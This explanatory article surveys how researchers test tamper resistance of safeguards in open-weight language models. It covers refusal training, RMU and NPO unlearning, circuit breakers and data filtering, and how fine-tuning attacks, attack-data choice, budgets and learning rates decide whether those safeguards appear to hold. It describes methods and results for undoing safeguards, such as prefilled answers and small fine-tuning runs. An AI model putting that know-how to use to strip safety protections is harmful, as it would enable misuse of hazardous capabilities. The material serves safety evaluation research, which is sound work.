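# Choice of attack datasets in tests of tamper resistance and unlearning

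## What does a fine-tuning test of a safeguard measure?

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in an AI model holds when someone alters the model itself. A safeguard here means any change to a model or its training data that should keep the model from showing a hazardous capability, such as expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Researchers mostly test tamper resistance by training the safeguarded model further on texts about the blocked subject, called the attack corpus, and measuring how much of the blocked knowledge it then shows. The evaluator chooses the attack corpus, and that choice can determine whether the safeguard passes the test.

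The tests matter most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) that determine what output a model produces from an input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers cannot recall released weights, and anyone can study, modify and share them. A developer that instead keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model can screen inputs and outputs. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out such screens, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the same person can change.

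*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that leading open-weight models trail the proprietary frontier by only several months. Methods for making these models safe lag further behind, and the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes them as immature. Removing a safeguard can be very cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several examples, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

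### Fine-tuning and its units

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on much less text than the original training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one). The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable.

An example is one stretch of text that the model processes in one go, such as an excerpt from a scientific paper or a question with its answer. The program groups examples into batches and updates the weights once after each batch. Each update is a step. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset.

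Readers can convert these units into one another only if the evaluator reports enough of them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked their models with batches of 16 examples and a window of 2,048 tokens, so each step covered at most 32,768 tokens. Their runs lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens in two passes through the corpus, or roughly 152 million distinct tokens. If another evaluator reports only that an attack ran for a hundred steps, readers cannot tell whether it used a hundred short questions or three million tokens of research papers.

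Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix $W$, it learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the model then uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. O'Brien and colleagues did two runs of each kind and averaged the four results.

### Four families of safeguard

The most common safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) shows how easy this training can be to bypass. A refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when asked plainly, and with 84.9% when also given the opening words of the answer.

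Unlearning is training a finished model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. The defender specifies that knowledge with a forget set and uses a retain set to represent what the model should keep. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result as a model that behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data. Retraining from scratch without the forget set would achieve this but costs too much, so researchers approximate it.

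One approximation is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU works on activations, the intermediate values that a model computes on the way from input to output. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(t) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(t) - h_0(t)\|^2$$

where $h(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at one layer, $h_0(t)$ is its value in the original model, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term drives activations on forget-set text towards a meaningless point. The second holds activations on retain-set text in place. Later layers then have to work from scrambled input whenever the forbidden subject comes up. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give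 a theoretical account of the effect: the scrambling lowers the model's confidence in its next token, and wrong or nonsensical answers follow.

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, works on outputs instead. It lowers the probability of the forget-set text itself. The older way to do so, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, and because its objective has no floor the model soon produces gibberish. NPO minimises

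$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\log(1 + r^{\beta})$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $r$ is a ratio: the probability that the model in training gives to a forget-set text after its prompt, divided by the probability that the original model gives to the same text. Once a text has become improbable the ratio is near zero, the loss flattens out, and the pressure on that text fades.

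Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues proposed, is closely related to RMU. Its training penalises any similarity in direction between the new and old activations on harmful text until the two are at right angles, while a retain set again protects everything else. In the test with supplied opening words, circuit breaking reduced the Llama model's compliance to 3.3%. That test used only prompts, however, and fine-tuning is a harder test. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed the earlier literature and found that attackers could consistently undo existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer.

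The remaining family of safeguards is pretraining filtering, in which developers remove documents on a topic from the training data and then train from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens this way. Their stricter filter removed any document containing two or more terms from a keyword list, which amounted to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

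### Hidden and absent knowledge

Knowledge is hidden if the weights still encode it but the model's answers no longer show it, and absent if the weights do not encode it at all. Fine-tuning only has to make hidden knowledge accessible again, so a small amount of text may be enough. To supply absent knowledge, an attacker needs a corpus that contains the facts, or at least material from which the model can infer them, and enough training for the model to learn them.

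Refusal training hides knowledge that the model still has. Filtering the training data comes closest to keeping the knowledge out, although a filter can miss documents, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. It is disputed whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it, and Li and colleagues' results for the unlearning method RMU support both views. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to pick out the right answers to test questions. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But they conceded that a method that alters only three layers "perhaps obfuscates" knowledge more than it unlearns it. When they fine-tuned an unlearned Mistral-7B on their cybersecurity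 forget set, it regained its performance.

So RMU failed as a defence for open weights, at least against an attacker with that corpus. It is harder to tell whether the knowledge had remained in the model after unlearning, because the corpus covered the subject of the test and the model could have relearned some of it from there.

### The WMDP benchmark

Evaluators usually measure whether knowledge "came back" with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built with subject experts for more than $200,000. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP to test a new unlearning method, with RMU as a baseline.

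For biology and cybersecurity, the benchmark also comes with forget and retain corpora. The biology forget corpus consists of scientific papers, including those the questions are based on, and the cybersecurity forget corpus consists of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain corpora cover general biology and general computing. For RMU, Li and colleagues used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of these retain corpora, because the method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But the score on the virology part of MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, because nothing in the retain set distinguished ordinary virology from the hazardous kind.

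Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. In the standard format, the model is given the question and all four options, and its answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability. O'Brien and colleagues found that the options can give away the answer, since always choosing the longest one gets 46% of the biology questions right. They made a subset of 868 questions by discarding those that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also used cloze scoring, in which the model is not given the list of options. The evaluator computes the probability of each answer's text, corrects for length, and takes the highest. For this format they removed the questions that make no sense without the list, which left 1,076.

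The scoring method alone can determine whether a safeguard appears to survive fine-tuning. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models and scored their answers both by letter and by the probability of the answer text. The models tended to return to the original model's accuracy when scored by letter. They did not recover in the same way when scored by the probability of the answer text, and the gap was widest for models unlearned with NPO.

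Whatever the format, WMDP measures proxy knowledge, not the ability to cause harm. Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed whatever their experts judged sensitive. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a working sequence of steps. If a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" on WMDP, the model's score on these questions stayed low after fine-tuning, and any claim about real misuse needs further argument.

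### One test from start to finish

The main experiment of O'Brien and colleagues shows where data choices enter.

1. The test starts with a safeguarded model, here one with filtered pretraining data. The defender's data are already inside it. O'Brien and colleagues had drawn up the filter's keyword list from the 24,453 documents of the WMDP biology forget corpus.
2. The evaluator chooses an attack corpus: its subject, its source, its format, and how close it lies to the defender's own data. O'Brien and colleagues used the same forget corpus that had shaped the filter.
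3. Fine-tuning follows, and with it the choice of how much text to use, how often to repeat it, and whether to mix in anything else. They ran two epochs, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. Mixing in Wikitext did not strengthen the attack, so they left it out.
4. The evaluator scores the model, which means choosing the questions and the format. They used the two reduced sets of biology questions, one by multiple choice and one by cloze scoring.

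The final score has to be compared with other models' scores, and choosing those models is also a choice about data. O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one, which shows how high the score could go, and with circuit-broken ones. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the safeguards added after training. Testers can also use a never-exposed control, a model that never saw the forget set and gets the same fine-tuning. Its gain shows how much a model learns from the attack corpus alone.

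Suppose a model scores 64% before unlearning and 31% after. If fine-tuning raises the score only to 35%, the safeguard may be strong, or the fine-tuning corpus may be too small, off the subject, or in a format that does not carry over to the questions. If the corpus is at fault, an attacker with better text would succeed where the evaluator failed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their own result, since a failed attack gives only a lower bound on what a better one could extract. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, it remains unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

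If fine-tuning lifts the score to 60% instead, the safeguard may have hidden the knowledge without removing it, or the corpus may have taught the answers. In the second case, even a model that had lost the knowledge would fail the test. Feng and colleagues call such added knowledge "information injection". It makes a safeguard look weaker than it is, while a weak corpus makes it look stronger. They conclude that current evaluation protocols may err in both directions.

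## What kinds of data do evaluators fine-tune on?

Evaluators have fine-tuned safeguarded models on at least six kinds of data: the defender's forget set, a retain set, general text such as Wikipedia articles, literature from the wider field, benchmark questions or text derived from them, and pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. Each kind implies a different attacker, so what a score after fine-tuning means can depend on the data used.

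Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, fine-tuned on four of the six kinds of data. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them on excerpts from the WMDP forget corpus, the WMDP retain corpus or Wikitext. They also attacked refusal-trained versions of the same model, using harmful requests paired with compliant answers, 16 or 64 at a time.

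The original model scored 70% on the WMDP biology questions, and the eight unlearned models scored between 24% and 32%. The best tampering attack on each model raised seven of them to between 57% and 71%. The eighth, trained with TAR, a method that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, reached only 36%, but it had also lost much of its fluency.

### Six kinds of attack data

An evaluator who fine-tunes on the forget set assumes that the attacker has the defender's own text or text that is equally useful. If the model's performance recovers, the safeguard has failed against that attacker, though the model may have learned the answers from the text rather than regained knowledge it already had. If performance does not recover, the result is some evidence that the safeguard works, because the attack data at least covered the right subject. O'Brien and colleagues' main result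 for filtered models is of this kind.

An attacker who uses a retain set needs only harmless text. In one run, Che and colleagues fine-tuned for a single step on 64 excerpts from WMDP's general-biology retain corpus, at most 33,000 tokens in total. This raised the WMDP score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Such a small amount of general biology text can hardly have taught a model the answers to hundreds of specialist questions, so most of the knowledge had probably survived the unlearning.

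The name "retain set" can mislead, however, because the defences in that study had used Wikitext as their retain text, so the biology excerpts were new to the unlearned models. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, instead attacked with text from the defender's own retain set. They were unlearning toxic language, with nontoxic text as the retain set, and ran relearning attacks (fine-tuning meant to bring back what unlearning removed) with each kind of text. On a GPT-2 Medium model with circuit breaking, ten toxic examples raised the toxicity score from 0.120 to 0.438, while a thousand nontoxic examples left it at 0.124. An evaluator who had run only the larger attack would have called the safeguard robust. The ten toxic examples also did more than restore the old behaviour, since the model had scored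 only 0.281 before unlearning.

Anyone can get general text, and a company that adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally undo a safeguard. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives a standard for interpreting a test that fine-tunes on such data. Harmless data should not bring back the target content in a model retrained without the forget set, so if the content returns after unlearning, the model still held it. A negative result shows very little about what an attacker could recover with better text.

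A fairly diligent attacker without access to a specialist corpus could collect literature from the wider field. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, fine-tuned models on medical text and measured how well they then predicted such text. They reported how much fine-tuning a safeguarded model needed to match an unprotected one. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model unlearned with RMU needed about two thirds as many tokens as a model trained without the medical documents, and a thirteenth as many as a model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed. *DETER* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress a subject during pretraining, uses the same kind of measure. A model can get better at predicting medical text by learning its vocabulary and style, so recovering the facts themselves may take more fine-tuning than this measure indicates.

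Evaluators fine-tune on benchmark questions mainly as a diagnostic, since few real attackers would try to pass the benchmark. The biology test in *RepSelect* (2026) starts from 189 WMDP questions and three paraphrases of each. It applies unlearning to all the paraphrases, fine-tunes on those from half of the questions, and scores the model on the other half. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a similar design with an 80/20 split. If the two parts are independent, a gain on the questions left out of fine-tuning suggests that unlearning hid the knowledge rather than removing it.

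Fine-tuning on questions could also make a model better at multiple choice in general. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing those their biology filter caught. The filtered model's score on the reduced set of WMDP questions rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the unfiltered model's rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. The format therefore explained little of the gap between them, although both models' original training had already included many such questions.

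Some evaluators fine-tune on pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers. An attacker with this data has examples of the behaviour but may know very little about the subject. Recovery here means that the model complies again, whether or not its answers are useful.

| Attack data | What the attacker has | If the model recovers | If it does not | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | The defender's text, or its equal | The safeguard fails against on-topic text, which may itself have taught the answers | The safeguard held against this text and this amount of training; other text might still work | O'Brien and colleagues: WMDP biology forget corpus, on filtered models |
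| Retain set | Harmless text, often from a neighbouring subject | The model probably still had the knowledge, unless the text contains the answers | Hazardous text could still succeed | Che and colleagues: 64 excerpts of general biology, on unlearned models |
| General text | Anything public, perhaps with no bad intent | The safeguard was hiding something and breaks in ordinary use | Almost no evidence about a determined attacker | Che and colleagues: 400 Wikitext excerpts, on unlearned models |
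| Wider domain literature | Papers and textbooks from the field | The amount of text needed gives a price for the attack | The text may lack the relevant facts | Rathi and Radford: medical text, on filtered and unlearned models |
| Benchmark questions or derived text | Part of the exam | Hidden knowledge, if the scored questions are independent of the attack data | The knowledge may be gone, or the attack too small | *RepSelect*: paraphrases of half the questions, scored on the other half |
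| Requests with compliant answers | Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Refusal is gone; the answers may still be wrong | Refusal held, or the model is too weak to give a usable answer | Che and colleagues: 16 or 64 pairs, on refusal-trained models |

### Matching the data to the safeguard

To undo refusal training, an attacker only needs to change how the model responds. A few dozen examples can do that, because a model that has learned to answer sixteen harmful questions will tend to answer others too.

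Examples of obliging answers cannot teach a model facts it never read, such as the properties of a virus. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of supplying the missing data to models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. The study compares a 3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data, one trained without viral data, and a "recovered" version that received the withheld data afterwards. All three were then fine-tuned on the same mixture of viral and non-viral measurements. On viral measurements that the models had not seen, the unfiltered model's rank correlation with the true values was 0.063 higher than the filtered model's. There was no measurable gap between the recovered and unfiltered models.

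A mismatched corpus therefore biases the test in the safeguard's favour. An evaluator who fine-tunes a filtered model on compliance pairs and then asks it biology questions should expect a low score, whether or not a good corpus would have defeated the safeguard.

Even a well-matched corpus can give misleading results. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports an experiment on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released. Some of the attention weights were rewritten in an equivalent form, which required no data or training and left the model's outputs unchanged. The unfiltered model then recovered more slowly under attack than the strongly filtered one. Slow recovery is therefore weaker evidence that facts are missing, because it can also result from how the weights are arranged. The result covers particular runs and a particular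 training budget, and it does not show that the filtered models held the knowledge.

### Knowledge and propensity

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering protects against bad behaviour as effectively as it protects against unwanted knowledge. They took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, both trained to follow instructions. One was pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for five epochs in batches of 16 (1,218 steps). GPT-4o then judged whether the models tried to comply with 250 other harmful requests and whether they succeeded.

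On average, versions of the filtered model withstood fine-tuning only slightly better than versions of the unfiltered one, and they were much easier to break with a prompt containing several examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well, which reverses the ranking from the biology experiments, where filtering lasted far longer. However, the circuit breakers had an advantage because their training data came from the same dataset as the attack.

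O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge in this sense is precise and comes from a small part of the training data, such as the details of a laboratory technique. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain way, such as being rude or going along with a harmful request, and needs no precise information. They suggest that filtering can durably keep out knowledge but not propensities. Maini and colleagues had proposed that a model sometimes needs to have seen harmful material to recognise and resist it. O'Brien and colleagues think this idea may hold for propensities but does not extend to scientific facts.

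The hypothesis fits what is known about fine-tuning. A model can probably learn a general habit of compliance from many kinds of harmless text, including any text in which people answer questions, so deleting toxic documents would not remove the habit. But the two sets of experiments differ in much more than what the safeguards target. The biology models were four times larger and had no separate instruction training, and the filters, attack corpora and scoring methods also differed. O'Brien and colleagues warn against extending results from such small models to large ones. A cleaner test would filter both kinds of content from one model's training data and attack that model with both kinds of data.

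Many real requests require a model both to be willing to answer and to know the answer. An attacker facing a filtered model that also refuses would need to fine-tune on both examples of compliance and a corpus of facts. A test that used only one of them would understate what that attacker could do.

### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest standardised comparison so far, deals with propensity. It tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences.

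Six of the nine attacks fine-tune on the same 1,350 harmful requests and answers, drawn from a corpus called Safe-RLHF-Alpaca. Two of these use the pairs unchanged, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA. Another uses a French translation, and three add wording like that used to persuade a model not to refuse. Two other attacks fine-tune on excerpts from BookCorpus, a collection of books, to imitate harmless adaptation. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of its weights.

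For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different learning rates, numbers of steps, prompt formats and, for LoRA, adapter sizes. They kept the most harmful result among the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search can select a model that has lost much of its general ability. For example, the version of Qwen3-8B that scored as most harmful under full fine-tuning fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

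The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automatic grader that rates from 0 to 1 how compliant, specific and convincing each answer is. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct without added defences, the average score was 0.85 after the malicious attacks and 0.35 after the harmless fine-tuning.

These scores measure harmful compliance and are a poor measure of domain knowledge. The toolkit includes WMDP, but Hossain and colleagues did not use it for their main comparison, and they left out safeguards that work by limiting a model's knowledge. A model's ability still affects its score. After the malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less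 convincing. A reader who saw only the total score might mistake that weakness for tamper resistance.

Hossain and colleagues built the benchmark because datasets, metrics and attack settings varied from paper to paper, which made earlier results hard to compare. They compare the tests used to evaluate four well-known defences and find that no two share a safety test and only two share a utility test, MMLU. They also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best methods resist several hundred.

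Fine-tuning every model on the same corpus makes the models comparable, but it does not reveal the worst case. The 40 trials vary almost everything except the training text. In a side experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger set of harmful examples raised the attack's best score from about 0.63 to 0.7, while a wider choice of optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight updates) did not strengthen the attack.

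The proportion of harmful data in the mixture also matters. Hossain and colleagues ran a weaker LoRA attack in which only 2% of the data was harmful and training stopped after at most 64 steps. A tuned version of the defence Booster held Qwen3-8B to a harmfulness score of 0.07 against this attack. Neither Booster nor a variant of TAR kept any of the three models tested below 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

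## How much attack data is used, and in what units?

Published attacks on safeguards have used between two and 80,000 training examples, according to O'Brien and colleagues, who compared their own attack with ten earlier studies. They included every study they knew of that fine-tuned an open-weight language model of at least a billion parameters to bring out dual-use biology knowledge. One of the ten is by Deeb and Roger, and the others are by Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Che, Łucki, Qian, Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi, each with colleagues. Tamirisa and colleagues also developed the defence TAR.

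### Eleven attacks compared

The table gives the largest number of steps, the largest batch size and the largest number of distinct examples in each study. The last two columns are calculated from those figures. The number of examples processed, counting repeats, is the number of steps times the batch size. The average number of passes through the data is that result divided by the number of distinct examples.

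| Study | Steps | Batch size | Distinct examples | Examples processed | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (2024) | 8 | 4 | 15 | 32 | 2.1 |
| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 15 | 4 | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Che and colleagues (2025) | 16 | 64 | 128 | 1,024 | 8 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) | 20 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| Muhamed and colleagues (2025) | 398 | 32 | 1,273 | 12,736 | 10 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) | 500 | 128 | 54,258 | 64,000 | 1.2 |
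| Qi and colleagues (2024) | 1,000 | 64 | 50,000 | 64,000 | 1.3 |
| Qian and colleagues (2025) | 1,470 | 4 | 735 | 5,880 | 8 |
| Deeb and Roger (2024) | 1,570 | 4 | 628 | 6,280 | 10 |
| Łucki and colleagues (2024) | 3,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| O'Brien and colleagues (2025) | 10,000 | 16 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 2 |

O'Brien and colleagues recorded each maximum separately, so a row could combine figures from different experiments. In most rows, though, the number of passes is whole or very nearly whole, as it would be for a single run. The row for Che and colleagues evidently omits their fine-tuning on 400 Wikitext excerpts.

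The figures show how long researchers trained, which may be much longer than they needed to break the safeguard. Qi and colleagues, for example, ran some attacks well past the point of success. A long run is evidence of a strong safeguard only if the safeguard was still working at the end. The table omits the extensive fine-tuning attacks described by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who did not report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

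### Steps, examples and tokens

The studies rank differently depending on the measure. Łucki and colleagues come second by steps but seventh by examples processed, because they trained on one example at a time. Tamirisa and colleagues come sixth by steps but second by distinct examples, because one of their steps could cover 128 examples.

Examples also differ in length. In their check on the multiple-choice format, O'Brien and colleagues used 98,764 documents containing about 35.55 million tokens, or about 360 tokens each. Their main attack used 80,000 examples of about 1,900 tokens each. The format check therefore used more examples but less than a quarter as many distinct tokens. Muhamed and colleagues used 1,273 examples, which is exactly the number of biology questions in WMDP, so their examples were probably questions.

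An example can also be just part of a document. The WMDP biology forget corpus has 24,453 papers, so the 80,000 examples in the main attack must be excerpts, a little more than three per paper.

Tokens measure the amount of text more directly, but a total that includes repeats can also mislead. Sheshadri and colleagues' 20 steps show a model the same two examples 20 times, which may be enough to bring back hidden knowledge. If the model lacks the knowledge, further passes can help it memorise the corpus but add no new information, so the number of distinct tokens limits what it can learn. An evaluator who reports only the total after many passes makes the attack look more demanding than it was, and the safeguard look stronger.

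### The attack on the filtered models

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues is the largest in the table by steps, distinct examples and examples processed. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a collection of web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half more specialised material, mainly academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and instruction-following examples. One training run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 processors. All the models had the same 6.9-billion-parameter design and training settings, so differences between them should come from the data.

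The strong filter applied the keyword rule in both phases of training, removing 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was identical in the first phase. In the second, it used a classifier to restore some of the documents the keywords had caught, so it removed only 4.96%. The classifier's threshold still favoured removal, since it rejected any document to which it gave more than about a 1% probability of containing the unwanted knowledge.

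Before the attack, the models scored as follows on the two reduced sets of WMDP biology questions. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Multiple choice (868 questions) | Cloze scoring (1,076 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget corpus and plotted the average scores from two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs over the 10,000 steps. They report that every model improved, but the filtered models remained noticeably below the unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning. Models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training.

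They call a filtered model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after the attack. They avoid the stronger term "tamper-robustness" because they do not expect filtering to withstand an arbitrary amount of high-quality data. They hope filtering will be enough against attackers who have little data.

The comparison also depends on how well the unfiltered model answers biology questions, and this one was fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. It reached 52.8%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scored 72.4%. A more capable model might learn more from the same papers, so the result may not hold for stronger models trained on filtered data.

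### How much of the removed text did the attack supply?

The reported settings allow a check on the size of the attack. With batches of 16 examples and a window of 2,048 tokens, the number of token positions in 10,000 steps is

$$10{,}000 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 = 327{,}680{,}000$$

O'Brien and colleagues report 305 million tokens, about 7% fewer, as expected if some excerpts did not fill the window. The attack made two passes over the data, so about 150 million of those tokens were distinct. Counting both passes, the attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

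The attack corpus was also small compared with the text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues give the removed share in documents, so any figure in tokens is an estimate. If the removed documents were of average length, the strong filter took out

$$0.0842 \times 500 + 0.0936 \times 50 \approx 47 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The distinct text in the attack would then equal very roughly 0.3% of the removed volume. Long documents have more chances to contain two keywords, so the removed documents were probably longer than average, which would make the true share lower.

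However, much of the removed text was harmless. In a labelled test set, only 44% of the documents that the keyword rule caught contained the unwanted kind of knowledge, even though more than a third of the whole set did. Documents with such knowledge are surely much rarer on the web, so a larger share of what the rule catches there would be false alarms.

Another of O'Brien and colleagues' filters gives a narrower estimate, because it removed a document only if the keyword rule caught it and the classifier gave it a probability above 50%. It removed 0.94% of documents in the first phase and 2.02% in the second. Assuming the same document length, that is about 5.7 billion tokens, and the attack corpus would equal a little under 3% of that total. On either estimate, the attacker in this test had a small fraction of the relevant text, though the two estimates of that fraction differ by a factor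 of about eight.

Equal amounts of text can also differ in their effect. In the later conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the attack with documents that the filter had removed. They took the 80,000 documents from the second training phase that the classifier rated highest, and compared 150 million tokens of this text with 150 million tokens of WMDP papers. The WMDP papers raised scores more, especially under cloze scoring, but the weakly filtered model resisted both. O'Brien and colleagues expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has all the removed text, not just the top-rated part.

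The experiments therefore give good evidence about an attacker with roughly 150 million tokens of specialist text, but much less about one with billions of tokens of less specialized text. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, and the extra cost is small. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing time.

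### Tests with a few dozen samples

Researchers still publish tests with far less attack data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that its defence makes unlearned models more resistant to relearning attacks using up to 60 samples. Even if each sample filled a 2,048-token window, the largest attack would use about 123,000 tokens, less than a thousandth of the distinct text in the attack on the filtered models.

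The small scale matters here because the defence, called BECON, works by slowing fine-tuning down. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $L_H(\theta)$ its loss on harmful text, which is a measure of how badly it predicts that text. Fine-tuning lowers the loss by moving the weights down its slope, or gradient, $\nabla L_H(\theta)$. A small move of length $\rho$ in the steepest direction lowers the loss by about

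$$\rho\,\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|$$

BECON trains the model to make this improvement small, so that the loss is nearly flat around the released weights. It also gives the loss much sharper curvature in some directions than in others, so a step size small enough for the sharply curved directions makes little progress in the rest.

The formula describes one small move from the released weights. An attacker who trains for longer may leave the flat region and then make faster progress, and a test with a few dozen samples may end before that happens. Nguyen and colleagues can use such a test to compare their defence with others under the same conditions. They would have to increase the amount of data until the defence failed to find out how much it withstands.

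A test with a small attack budget is more informative when the safeguard fails. Che and colleagues undid much of the effect of six unlearning methods with a single step on 64 biology excerpts. This was enough to show that the unlearning in those models was vulnerable, since a larger budget could only have helped the attacker. When a safeguard survives a small attack, the attack may simply have stopped too soon, so a small budget biases the test towards the safeguard.

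### The same data at different learning rates

Attacks with the same data can also differ greatly in strength. One reason is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. In its simplest form, fine-tuning updates the weights by the rule

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $t$ counts the steps, $L$ is the loss on the training text and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the model hardly changes in the time available. If it is too high, training becomes unstable and ruins the model.

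In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) kept the data fixed and varied the learning rate over a thirtyfold range. They attacked nine models that other researchers had protected by unlearning or related methods, plus the strongly filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues. Each attack trained the model on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. Training lasted at most 510 steps in batches of six, which is three passes through the attack data. It ended early if the model got more than 60% of the test questions right or became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

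The table shows six of the models, including an unprotected Llama model for comparison. Scores and step counts are averages over three runs. The lowest rate was $10^{-6}$, except for the filtered model, where it was $10^{-5}$. The highest was $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for all of them.

| Model | Score before attack | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |
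| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 65.1% after 23 steps |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1% | 59.5% after 300 steps | 64.3% after 23 steps |
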